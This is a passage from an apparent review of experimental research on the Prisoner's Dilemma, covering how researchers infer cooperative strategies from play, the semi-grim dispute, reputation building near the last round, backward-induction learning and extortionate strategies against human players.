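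Cooperating after defection was much rarer in the sequential dilemmas, at 17 per cent of the online workers' responses to defection and 10 per cent of the students'. In those games, cooperating after defection could only lose the second mover money. A player who sees only part of the history can still hope that an unseen player has cooperated or that a later one will follow her example. She may also be unconditionally generous or not paying attention, and her move alone does not show which of these reasons explains it.

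### What one label can predict

Under the simple model, a person's type in one game predicts her type in some games but not others. Someone who cooperates conditionally when defecting pays 800 and leaves her partner with 180 should also do so in the other seven games. Someone who free-rides when defecting pays 600 and leaves her partner with 20 should free-ride in all eight. But someone who cooperates conditionally in the 600/20 game could be either type in the 800/180 game.

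An experimenter who wants to use second-mover choices to group reliable cooperators should therefore use games in which defecting is very tempting. A test for committed free riders should offer little temptation. Because choices are noisy, several games would be better than one.

Predicting a person's behavior in a group from her choices in a pair requires another assumption, about how she weighs her lead over several people. In the Zurich game, a member who gives less than the other three can give one more token at a cost of 0.6, which reduces her lead over each of them by one token. If she cares about her average lead, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, she will match the others only if β is above 0.6. If she minds her lead over each groupmate as much as she would mind it over a single partner, she will match them if β is above 0.2. A person with the average β of 0.41 would be a free rider under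 the first assumption and a conditional cooperator under the second.

Thöni and Volk's finding that conditional cooperators are about equally common at different marginal returns is compatible with the Nottingham results. When contributing to a public good costs more, a person can match others less generously and still be classified as a conditional cooperator, because her contributions still rise with theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where she can only cooperate or defect, a similar change in willingness can change her type.

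Payoffs can be a good guide to how strangers will behave, even when their type is unknown. In the 64-game experiment, first movers expected second movers to cooperate 85 per cent of the time when defecting paid 400 and 24 per cent of the time when it paid 1,000. Second movers actually cooperated 97 and 20 per cent of the time.

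## Inferring strategies from repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

A second mover in a one-shot game can face only two situations, and an experimenter can ask her about both. When the same two people play repeatedly, the number of situations grows quickly. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are four possible histories before round two, 16 before round three and 64 before round four. A strategy for four rounds has to cover 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 situations, but playing those rounds once shows a player's choice in only four of them.

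A strategy for a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma specifies a move after each of 85 possible histories, but one play of the game shows only four of those moves. Much of the difference between strategies is in the other 81, since Tit-for-Tat, Grim and unconditional cooperation all cooperate until somebody defects. Some researchers estimate the unobserved moves statistically, by pooling the choices of many people. Others ask subjects to write their strategies down.

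### Estimating strategies from moves

The usual statistical approach is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It is a mixture model like those that researchers fit to public-goods data, except that its types are complete strategies. The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies, such as Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim. Each one specifies a move for the next round based on the history of the game.

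In each round, a subject makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and trembles, making the opposite move, with probability γ. If her moves agree with strategy k in m rounds and disagree with it in n rounds, their probability under that strategy is

P(k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

The researcher calculates this likelihood for every subject and every candidate, usually assuming that each subject keeps one strategy in all the games analysed. A computer then finds the tremble rate γ and the population shares π_k that make everybody's moves as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

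Σ_i ln( Σ_k π_k × P_i(k) ),

where i runs over the subjects.

Suppose that γ is 10 per cent and that a subject's partner cooperates, defects, and then cooperates twice. The subject cooperates twice, defects, and cooperates again. With C for cooperation and D for defection, the candidates compare as follows:

| Round | Partner | Subject | Tit-for-Tat prescribes | Grim prescribes | Always Defect prescribes |
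|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | C | C | D |
| 3 | C | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | D | D |
| **Likelihood** | | | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.0009 |

Her moves agree with Tit-for-Tat in all four rounds, so its likelihood is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. They agree with Grim in three rounds, so its likelihood is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073. Both strategies defect in round three in response to the partner's defection, and they differ only in round four, when Tit-for-Tat cooperates again and Grim keeps defecting.

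If the three strategies were equally common, the probability that this subject was using Tit-for-Tat would be 0.656/(0.656 + 0.073 + 0.0009), or 90 per cent. If she did the same in a second game, it would be 99 per cent.

The estimated shares allow for people whose mistakes make them look like another type, so they can differ from a simple head count. Suppose that 100 people meet this partner and all play C, C, D in the first three rounds, and that 60 of them cooperate in round four. If Tit-for-Tat and Grim are the only candidates and the tremble rate is known to be 10 per cent, the estimated share of Tit-for-Tat players is 62.5 per cent. With that share, 90 per cent of Tit-for-Tat players cooperate as intended in round four and 10 per cent of Grim players cooperate by mistake, which gives the observed cooperation rate of 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.

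Cooperative strategies differ only in how they play after a defection, so very cooperative groups provide little evidence about which ones people use. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play seven indefinitely repeated games, some with another person and some with an AI chatbot. When people played the chatbot and could not send it messages, 46.5 per cent of rounds came after a defection in the same game. When they could, cooperation rose sharply and that share fell to about 16 per cent.

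As in any mixture model, the results also depend on the list of candidate strategies. Two analyses of the same treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment produced different estimates. One used a list of pure strategies, which prescribe a definite move in every situation, and estimated that 55 per cent of subjects played Tit-for-Tat. The other, by Yves Breitmoser, allowed mixed strategies, which leave some moves to chance, and estimated that 90 per cent played a single mixed strategy called semi-grim. Since both used the same moves, the moves alone are not enough to tell which list was right.

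### Having subjects write their strategies

Researchers can check a list of candidate strategies by asking subjects to state their own. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects play ordinary games and then specify a move for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. The experimenters eventually used these plans to play on the subjects' behalf. Most subjects chose Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Grim, and their choices varied systematically with the payoffs and the continuation probability.

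Dal Bó and Fréchette then tested whether statistical methods could recover these strategies from the moves alone. The methods worked fairly well, but only under certain conditions. The list of candidates must include the strategies people are using, because the methods assign a missing strategy's share to a related one. That may do little harm if the missing strategy is a slightly more forgiving version of Tit-for-Tat, but it can mislead if the nearest candidate implies a different motive. The games must also contain enough play after defections to tell the candidates apart, as in round four of the example.

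These subjects could choose only definite moves, except in one treatment that also offered a strategy of cooperating with the same probability in every round. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let subjects set a different probability of cooperating for each situation. Of 158 people at Purdue University, 124 passed a quiz and played 60 games with a continuation probability of 0.95, or an average of 20 rounds per game.

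After ten ordinary games, subjects used sliders to set their probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each slider had 101 positions, which allowed about 10.5 billion possible strategies. In the next ten games, subjects could override their strategy. In the last 40, their strategy determined their choices, and they could revise it once, halfway through.

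In the last 20 games, 83 of the 124 strategies (67 per cent) were partly random. Of the 39 pure strategies, 37 were Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Grim, although many others were available. About another quarter of subjects wrote a strategy close to one of these three. The most common clearly mixed strategies were noisy versions of Tit-for-Tat. A typical one cooperated 95 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 60 per cent after only the subject had defected, 25 per cent after only her partner had defected, and 10 per cent after mutual defection.

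The sliders may have exaggerated the amount of mixing. Only two of the 101 positions produced a definite move, so a subject who set a slider carelessly would almost always appear to be randomising. Subjects may also have randomised to approximate longer-memory rules they could not write, such as "defect only after two defections in a row".

Romero and Rosokha ran further sessions in which subjects first chose between a definite and a random rule and could base their rules on up to eight previous rounds. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but subjects used fewer mixed strategies with one-round memory and more pure strategies with longer memory. So some of the randomness in the main experiment was probably a rough form of patience.

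Mixing also declined with experience. When subjects could revise their plans, 67 of the 84 with mixed strategies did, compared with 8 of the 38 with pure ones. Forty-eight subjects made their strategies less random, and 24 made them more random. Subjects had a reason to randomize less, because less random strategies earned more against the strategies others had written, and those close to Grim and Tit-for-Tat did best.

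Romero and Rosokha simulated what would happen if people kept revising their plans as they had during the experiment. About 90 per cent of the simulated strategies ended up close to Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect, in roughly equal numbers. The simulation assumes everyone learns by the same process, an assumption the experiment did not test.

### The semi-grim dispute

Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most cooperators do not follow Tit-for-Tat or Grim. A semi-grim player cooperates about 90 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 10 per cent after mutual defection, and 30 per cent after a round in which only one player defected, whichever of them it was. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this on 12 experiments with more than 1,900 subjects and almost 145,000 decisions. In the second half of each session, when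 subjects had gained experience, they cooperated at the following rates:

| Previous round | Tit-for-Tat | Grim | Semi-grim | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Subject cooperated, partner defected | 0% | 0% | 30% | 33% |
| Subject defected, partner cooperated | 100% | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |

After cooperating with a partner who defected, people cooperated again 33 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after mutual defection. If they had been following Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Grim with occasional random errors, the two rates would have been about the same, because all three strategies prescribe defection in both situations. Tit-for-Tat also prescribes cooperation after a player has defected on a cooperator. In that situation, people cooperated only slightly more often than after a partner had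 defected on them, so their behaviour was not reciprocity in the Tit-for-Tat sense.

Semi-grim play is still conditional cooperation in a broader sense. If a semi-grim player has just cooperated, she cooperates again with a probability of 90 per cent if her partner also cooperated and 30 per cent if the partner defected. But her response to the partner's last move is not fixed, so someone who wanted to exploit her could not be sure when she would forgive.

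Averages like these can also arise when nobody randomises. Suppose nine Grim players and one unconditional cooperator each play five rounds with someone who always defects. Each Grim player cooperates in round one and defects from then on, so they make only one choice immediately after cooperating with a defector. The unconditional cooperator makes four such choices, in rounds two to five, and cooperates every time. The group therefore cooperates in 4 of 13 such choices, or 31 per cent, although one person made all four of the cooperative choices.

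Backhaus and Breitmoser acknowledge this selection problem and therefore also looked at individuals. Among subjects who had been in a given situation at least five times, they counted those whose cooperation rate there differed significantly from 50 per cent. This was true of 92 per cent of subjects after mutual cooperation, but only 31 per cent after they had cooperated with a defector.

The test is demanding because a subject with five observations passes only if she makes the same move all five times. But a Tit-for-Tat player who made the wrong move by mistake a tenth of the time would still pass at least 43 per cent of the time, however many observations she had. The result suggests that many subjects really were inconsistent in this situation.

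The main evidence comes from comparing two kinds of population. In one, cooperators follow pure strategies with trembles. Backhaus and Breitmoser favoured this version by letting people randomise in the first round and change strategy between games, and by picking the best-fitting combination separately for each of 32 treatments, from about 10^46 possible combinations in all. In the other population, some people nearly always defect, and the rest belong to two types, each with its own five probabilities of cooperating.

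On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the mixed-strategy version scored 20,410 in the second halves of sessions and the pure-strategy version 22,070. In the first halves the scores were 24,202 and 24,919. This is strong evidence against the idea that people in ordinary play follow a few definite rules and make mistakes equally often in every situation.

If mistakes can be more common in some situations than in others, the dispute is partly about words. Someone who means to play Tit-for-Tat but fails to retaliate a third of the time makes nearly the same moves as someone who randomises after a defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser think that subjects experience their decisions as deliberate, and that randomisation is the best description available to an observer. In their explanation, people expect cooperation after mutual cooperation and defection after mutual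 defection, and are unsure what to expect otherwise.

### How large are the trembles?

Backhaus and Breitmoser also assigned each subject to the strategy that best fitted her moves. When they allowed only pure strategies, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Grim was the best fit for 74 per cent of subjects. When they added semi-grim strategies, these were the best fit for 61 per cent, and the shares of Tit-for-Tat and Grim fell to 8 and 5 per cent.

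This classification assumes a tremble rate of only 1 per cent. With 3 per cent, the share of semi-grim players falls to 52 per cent. A low tremble rate is hard on pure strategies, because a single departure makes them very improbable. Suppose that the subject in the worked example plays a second game with an identical partner, and this time cooperates in all four rounds. Over the two games she has followed Tit-for-Tat in seven rounds out of eight. The likelihoods for the eight moves are:

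| | Tremble of 1% | Tremble of 3% | Tremble of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Semi-grim, cooperating 90% of the time in round one | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

She is classified as a semi-grim player at the two lower tremble rates and as a Tit-for-Tat player at the highest. Backhaus and Breitmoser chose 1 and 3 per cent to cover the range of noise in Breitmoser's earlier estimates, but Anwar and Georgalos estimated rates between 9 and 17 per cent in their own experiment. The individual classification is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison of populations, which estimated the tremble rate from the data without limiting it.

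Using a single error rate for everybody is also a problem because some people are more careful than others. Someone who intends to play Tit-for-Tat might depart from it in 6 of 20 rounds. At a common error rate of 10 per cent, her moves are about four times as likely under a strategy of tossing a coin every round as under Tit-for-Tat. At her own rate of 30 per cent, they are about five times as likely under Tit-for-Tat. An estimate with one rate may therefore classify careless conditional cooperators as random players if the list of strategies includes a random one. James Bland proposed models with varying error rates in 2020, and Romero and Rosokha note that giving each strategy its own rate could improve the fit of their estimates.

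### Does anybody write a semi-grim strategy?

Romero and Rosokha designed their experiment so that subjects could build semi-grim exactly, using five sliders. None of the 124 did, and only ten strategies fitted even a definition that allowed 25 percentage points of leeway. Yet when Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's 2015 list of candidate strategies to the moves that the subjects' strategies had made, they estimated that 35 per cent of subjects were playing semi-grim.

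Semi-grim can fit the play of people using very different strategies. Breitmoser's version left the first round unspecified, so it could fit people who began by cooperating or by defecting. After that, about 80 per cent of play followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where semi-grim, Tit-for-Tat and Grim make almost the same moves. For the remaining 20 per cent, it had an adjustable probability of cooperating. It could therefore fit people who had written strategies close to Grim, Tit-for-Tat and even Always Defect.

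Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that the list left out many of the strategies that subjects had written, so the method had to misclassify the subjects who wrote them. In their own simulations, each with 50 subjects playing pure strategies, the method classified the strategies as pure 93 per cent of the time and as semi-grim less than 2 per cent.

These simulations don't fully answer the objection, because most of Romero and Rosokha's subjects had written mixed strategies. A better answer is that Backhaus and Breitmoser also fitted models in which cooperators could have any probability of cooperating in each situation, so noisy Tit-for-Tat could have emerged. These models did not fit clearly better than those restricted to semi-grim. Backhaus and Breitmoser also included the first round in their estimates, unlike the 2015 estimates.

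Their other objection is that people behave differently when they commit to a plan, and Romero and Rosokha's data support it. In the first ten games, which subjects played in the ordinary way, they cooperated 35 per cent of the time after a partner had defected on them and 45 per cent after they had defected on a partner, which is fairly close to semi-grim. When the subjects' plans took over, the first figure fell to 17 per cent, and to 12 per cent in the last 20 games, while the second was initially still 46 per cent. The same people looked roughly semi-grim in ordinary play but wrote plans that were noisy versions of Tit-for-Tat.

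Backhaus and Breitmoser attribute this to a plan spreading risk over many games. Someone who would refuse to pay $4 for an even chance of winning $10 might pay $80 for twenty such chances, because the total is much more predictable. In the same way, someone writing a plan for 20 games can be bolder than someone deciding one move at a time. Romero and Rosokha suggest that subjects may also have thought harder while writing their plans, or have learned from experience.

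Experience alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In the 12 experiments with ordinary play, when a partner had just defected on them, people cooperated slightly more often in the second half of a session than in the first. Subjects were harsher under the strategy method here, whereas Brandts and Charness found that subjects punished less under it.

The semi-grim figures are better for predicting what people will do in an ordinary repeated game, because they describe ordinary moves. The written plans are better evidence of what people consider a sensible rule. They also show that a good statistical fit doesn't prove that anybody has a particular strategy in mind.

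### Starting and reacting

Backhaus and Breitmoser's preferred description divides people into defectors, "strong" cooperators and "cautious" cooperators. The two cooperative types react in the same way from round two on, but in the first round strong cooperators cooperate more than 90 per cent of the time in most treatments and cautious ones between 20 and 50 per cent.

How many people belong to each type depends on the gap between the continuation probability δ and a threshold,

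δ* = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 0.6. Above it, cooperating earns more than defecting against a partner who is equally likely to be using Grim or Always Defect. Cooperators replace defectors as δ rises towards the threshold, and beyond it the strong cooperators begin to outnumber the cautious ones.

Payoffs had much less influence on how cooperators reacted after the first round. They sometimes cooperated after a one-sided defection even in games where the continuation probability was too low for Grim to be an equilibrium. In the one-shot sequential dilemmas, by contrast, second movers became less willing to reward cooperation when defecting paid more. In repeated games, incentives seem to affect mainly whether people start by cooperating.

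### The same strategy for different reasons

Even when subjects choose a strategy from a menu, their choice does not show why they made it. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) analyses the choices of 394 Purdue students, who played 25 games with changing partners and a continuation probability of 0.75. At the start of each game, students chose one of ten strategies to play for them, including Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, Grim, and stricter and more lenient variants. In the first and last games, they also estimated what proportion of the others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

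Two of the students chose Always Defect in a version of the game where mutual cooperation paid only 32 points per round. One was certain that everyone else would choose Always Defect too. The other expected half of them to do so and the other half to choose a strategy that cooperates first and answers each defection with two of its own. Defecting on a cooperator paid 50, cooperating with a defector 12, and mutual defection 25. Over the four rounds that a game lasts on average, the choices are worth:

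| | Partner always defects | Partner cooperates until provoked |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 100 | 125 |
| Grim, if mutual cooperation pays 32 | 87 | 128 |
| Grim, if mutual cooperation pays 48 | 87 | 192 |

Given their beliefs, both students were right to prefer Always Defect to Grim. The second expected 112.5 points from Always Defect and would have expected 107.5 from Grim. If mutual cooperation had earned each player 48 points, as it did for another group of students, she would have expected 139.5 from Grim, a good reason to cooperate. The first student would still have earned more by defecting. An experimenter who saw only their strategies would call both free riders, although the first is a pessimist and the second would cooperate for a higher reward.

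Gill and Rosokha sorted students by how they reason about others. A level-1 player assumes that others choose strategies at random, and a level-2 player assumes that others are level-1. Allowing for errors that cost up to about 11 per cent of the possible payoff, they classified 15 per cent of students as clearly level-1 and 20 per cent as clearly level-2 in the first game. In the last game, the figures were 8 and 33 per cent. In both games, about a third of students fitted neither description, and the rest fitted both.

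When Gill and Rosokha assigned the ambiguous students to the closer level, 84 per cent of level-2 students chose Always Defect in the first game if mutual cooperation paid 32. If it paid 48, no level-2 student chose a strategy that began by defecting.

In the first game, the students stated their beliefs only after choosing a strategy, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify the choice. But in their earlier study of the same experiment, published in 2024, Gill and Rosokha found that beliefs also respond to experience. Students who met a cooperative partner became more optimistic and cooperated more in later games. The computer assigned partners at random, so cooperative people choosing one another cannot explain this effect.

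People's expectations also depend on the kind of partner they think they have. Anwar and Georgalos told some subjects that they were playing with an AI chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2, and others that they were playing with another person. Both groups could chat before every round. The estimated share of Tit-for-Tat was 40 per cent among those playing with a person and zero among those playing with the chatbot. The estimated share of unconditional cooperation was 15 per cent with a person and 40 per cent with the chatbot.

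This suggests that the label describes how someone plays with a particular kind of opponent and may not apply with other kinds. The evidence is limited because the chatbot nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. Some apparent unconditional cooperators may have been Tit-for-Tat players who never faced a defection.

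## Cooperating until the last round: how conditional cooperators are exploited

A selfish player may also copy Tit-for-Tat so that others mistake her for a conditional cooperator. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that this can benefit her even when both players know which round is the last, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in that case. Their model changes one assumption by letting one player, Ann, think there is some chance that the other, Ben, can only play Tit-for-Tat.

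If Ben is selfish, he has a reason to hide it. As long as he cooperates, Ann cannot tell whether he is selfish or a Tit-for-Tat player. A Tit-for-Tat player never defects first, so if Ben does, she learns that he is selfish, and by backward induction both then defect until the end of the game.

Suppose Ann and Ben, who are both selfish, play three rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player earns 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Ann plans to cooperate in the first two rounds unless Ben defects, and to defect in the third.

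| Round | Ann | Ben, if he is a Tit-for-Tat player | Ben, if he is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Ann's total** | | 10 | 4 |
| **Ben's total** | | 6 | 8 |

A selfish Ben earns 8 by imitating Tit-for-Tat for one round. If he defected from the start, he would earn 4, then 1, then 1, for a total of 6.

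This works only if Ann will risk cooperating in round two. If she believes that Ben is a Tit-for-Tat player with probability p, her plan is worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. Defecting throughout would earn her 4 in the first round, when both kinds of Ben cooperate, and 1 in each later round, for a total of 6, so her plan is at least as good if p is 1/3 or more. Her remaining options, such as defecting from round two on, are worth 5 + 3p, which also equals 6 when p is 1/3.

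Ann needs less trust in Ben when the game is longer. She can cooperate until he defects and then defect for good. Over n rounds, she earns 2n more than she would from mutual defection if he plays Tit-for-Tat, and at most 1 less if he doesn't. Her expected gain is therefore at least 2pn − 1, where p is the probability that he plays Tit-for-Tat. In a 20-round game, if p is one in ten, she can expect to gain at least 3 points.

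Kreps and colleagues use this guarantee to show that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a probability of one in ten, their formula implies that a selfish Ben is certain to copy Tit-for-Tat while more than 52 rounds remain, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. They acknowledge that the limit is very loose. For a probability of one in three, the formula gives 17 rounds, although in the example Ben copies Tit-for-Tat in a three-round game.

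Even if Ann knows that Ben is selfish, he will keep up the imitation as long as he is not sure that she knows. She will pretend to believe it, because both of them earn more that way.

However, in the model of Kreps and colleagues, a rule of copying the partner's last move supports cooperation more reliably than a preference for matching does. Suppose Ann suspects that Ben prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, but everyone knows that she is selfish. Ben then expects her to defect in the last round and defects too, since his preference gives him no reason to cooperate with a defector, and the usual unravelling follows. Kreps and colleagues show that, with this preference, cooperation requires each player to suspect the other of having it, and even then it is only one of the possible equilibria.

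In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly and concluded that it predicts behaviour well. But such a test does not show how much of the cooperation in an experiment comes from imitators.

### Asking separately about the last round

Cooperation usually collapses at the end of a repeated game. Selfish players may stop cooperating because they have no future rounds left to protect, and genuine conditional cooperators may stop because they expect the selfish players to. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, distinguished between these explanations by asking people for separate decisions in the two situations.

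In an experiment at Tilburg University, 180 people played a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs, with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Mutual cooperation paid 22 points, mutual defection 15, exploiting a cooperator 33, and being exploited 10. In the main treatment, players made their decisions in each round before they knew whether it was the last. The first mover chose one move to apply if the game continued and one to apply if it ended. For each case, the second mover chose a response to cooperation and a response to defection. The computer then revealed whether the game was over and applied the relevant decisions.

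A second mover who returns cooperation while the game continues, but not in the last round, is cooperating for strategic reasons. Her expectations about the first mover cannot explain the difference, because she knows what the first mover has done in both cases. Reuben and Suetens call this pattern reputation building, and they call matching the first mover's choice in both cases strong reciprocity.

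| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | If this is the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Match the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Match the first mover | Match the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other plans | | | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57 per cent of the second movers' cooperative acts, unconditional cooperation for 17 per cent and strong reciprocity for 14 per cent. This treatment had only 30 second movers, so the share of strong reciprocators represents about two people, but the gap between 33 and 6 per cent is still too large to be due to chance. Reuben and Suetens may have underestimated strategic cooperation, since each person played only one game and people often learn to cooperate strategically with experience.

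The distinction greatly changes the count of conditional cooperators. Second movers matched the first mover in 39 per cent of their choices while the game continued, but in 16 per cent in the last round. The question format does not seem to explain the difference, because a control group who knew before each round whether it was the last matched in 17 per cent of last rounds.

Even 16 per cent is low compared with the rates in one-shot sequential dilemmas. With these payoffs, an inequality-averse second mover rewards cooperation in the last round if her β is above 11/23, or about 0.48. The hardest of the eight games in the Nottingham and Mechanical Turk experiments had the same threshold, and 27 to 32 per cent of people cooperated conditionally in it.

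Reuben and Suetens calculate that if they had asked for a single response to each move, without distinguishing the last round, they would have classified 31 per cent of choices as conditional cooperation. Of those choices, 64 per cent would have come from reputation building and 12 per cent from strong reciprocity. Researchers who classify people by their contributions in the early rounds of a repeated game, whether with a fitted line or a mixture model, have the same problem telling these motives apart. Reuben and Suetens also cite an experiment by Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, which found no correlation between using cooperative strategies in a repeated game and giving money away in a one-shot game.

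A first mover's defection in the last round is poor evidence of their preferences. Cooperation was 32.9 percentage points lower in the last round than in earlier rounds. First movers who expected second movers to defect accounted for 18.6 points of this drop, and strategic second movers for 13.6. Some of those first movers might have cooperated if they had trusted their partners to do the same.

Given how first movers reacted, second movers gained nothing on average from imitation, since reputation building was worth 48.0 points and always defecting 48.1. Reuben and Suetens also calculate that a selfish second mover should prefer reputation building if at least 2.8 per cent of first movers are strong reciprocators. The figure is this low partly because the continuation probability was 60 per cent, and at 61 per cent selfish players could sustain cooperation without any reciprocators. At a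 continuation probability of 50 per cent, the same formula requires 22 per cent of first movers to be strong reciprocators. It also assumes that selfish first movers cooperate until the last round, whereas 39 per cent of first movers' plans were to defect whether or not the round was the last.

### Defecting earlier with experience

When players know which round is the last, those who learn to reason by backward induction should defect earlier and earlier. To test whether people learn this, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one for *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner.

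The games lasted four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39, but exploiting a cooperator paid 63 in the mild version and 87 in the tempting one, and being exploited paid 22 or 5. For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a player must think it that her partner is using Grim rather than Always Defect for Grim to be the better of the two. First-round cooperation followed this figure closely:

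| Game | Belief needed for Grim to pay | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, tempting | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 rounds, mild | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, tempting | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, mild | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between the four-round and eight-round games in the two middle rows. The eight-round game needs twice as many steps of backward induction, but both games require the same belief. This is evidence against the common view that long games produce more cooperation because backward induction takes more steps.

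With practice, most players settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. Such a player cooperates as long as her partner does, up to a round she has chosen, and then defects for good. In the mild eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57 per cent in the first game to 89 per cent in the last. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten games.

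People who learn to use a threshold stop defecting at random in early rounds, which raises cooperation, while people who learn to defect just before their partners do lower it. Overall cooperation in the mild eight-round game therefore rose from 48 per cent in the first game to 61 per cent in the eighth, then fell to 52 per cent in the thirtieth. These opposing effects explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 because people were still learning to cooperate early, whereas learning backward induction would have moved it earlier.

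Cooperation can unravel very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person and simulated 1,000 games. In the mild eight-round version, cooperation was still falling at the end of the simulation but remained above 80 per cent in the first round, while in the other versions it soon dropped below 10 per cent. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulations sped up the decline only a little, which is some evidence against the view that a few committed cooperators keep everyone else cooperating.

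Threshold players are hard to classify from the early rounds, because someone who plans to defect in round six makes the same moves in the first five as a Tit-for-Tat or Grim player, as long as her partner cooperates.

### Extortion

A player need not wait for the last round to profit from a conditional cooperator. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains from cooperation throughout a long game, whatever the partner does. They satisfy

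own average payoff − P = χ × (partner's average payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. With χ = 3, the player gains three points over mutual defection for every point that her partner gains.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy with an extortion factor of 3 is the following:

| Previous round | Extortioner cooperates with probability | Change from her last move |
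|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove their result with determinants, but the last column gives a simpler explanation. It shows her probability of cooperating in the next round minus her last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling.

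Each change also equals 1/26 of the sum (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1). After mutual cooperation, for example, the sum is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. If the changes average zero, so does this sum, which gives the formula above with χ = 3. The argument does not depend on the partner's strategy.

The partner still earns more by cooperating more:

| Partner cooperates | Partner earns per round | Extortioner earns per round |
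|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner who cares only about her own earnings therefore does best to cooperate in every round, even though the extortioner then cooperates in only 7 of every 11. If the extortioner might change her strategy, the partner can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. As the extortion factor grows, the most the partner can earn falls towards 1, so she has less reason to cooperate.

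The extortioner is also a conditional cooperator, because she cooperates more often after her partner has cooperated. Tit-for-Tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of 1. An experimenter who fitted strategies to a short record of an extortioner's moves could easily classify her as a Tit-for-Tat player who makes mistakes.

### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told whether their opponent was a person. About half faced an extortionate program. The others faced a generous one, which let the student stay ahead whenever the pair fell short of full cooperation. Each program had a mild and a strong version. The strong extortioner had an extortion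 factor of 3 and defected in the first round and after every mutual defection. The strong generous program cooperated in the first round and whenever the student had cooperated in the previous round.

Both extortionate programs outscored their human partners, while both generous programs scored less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. The strong extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round and its partners about 12.8 cents, while the strong generous program averaged 23.7 cents and its partners about 28 cents.

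The extortioners earned less because the students cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for the generous programs. The gap widened over time. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, although cooperating in every round would have earned them the most. Only one of the 30 students facing a generous program never cooperated in those rounds.

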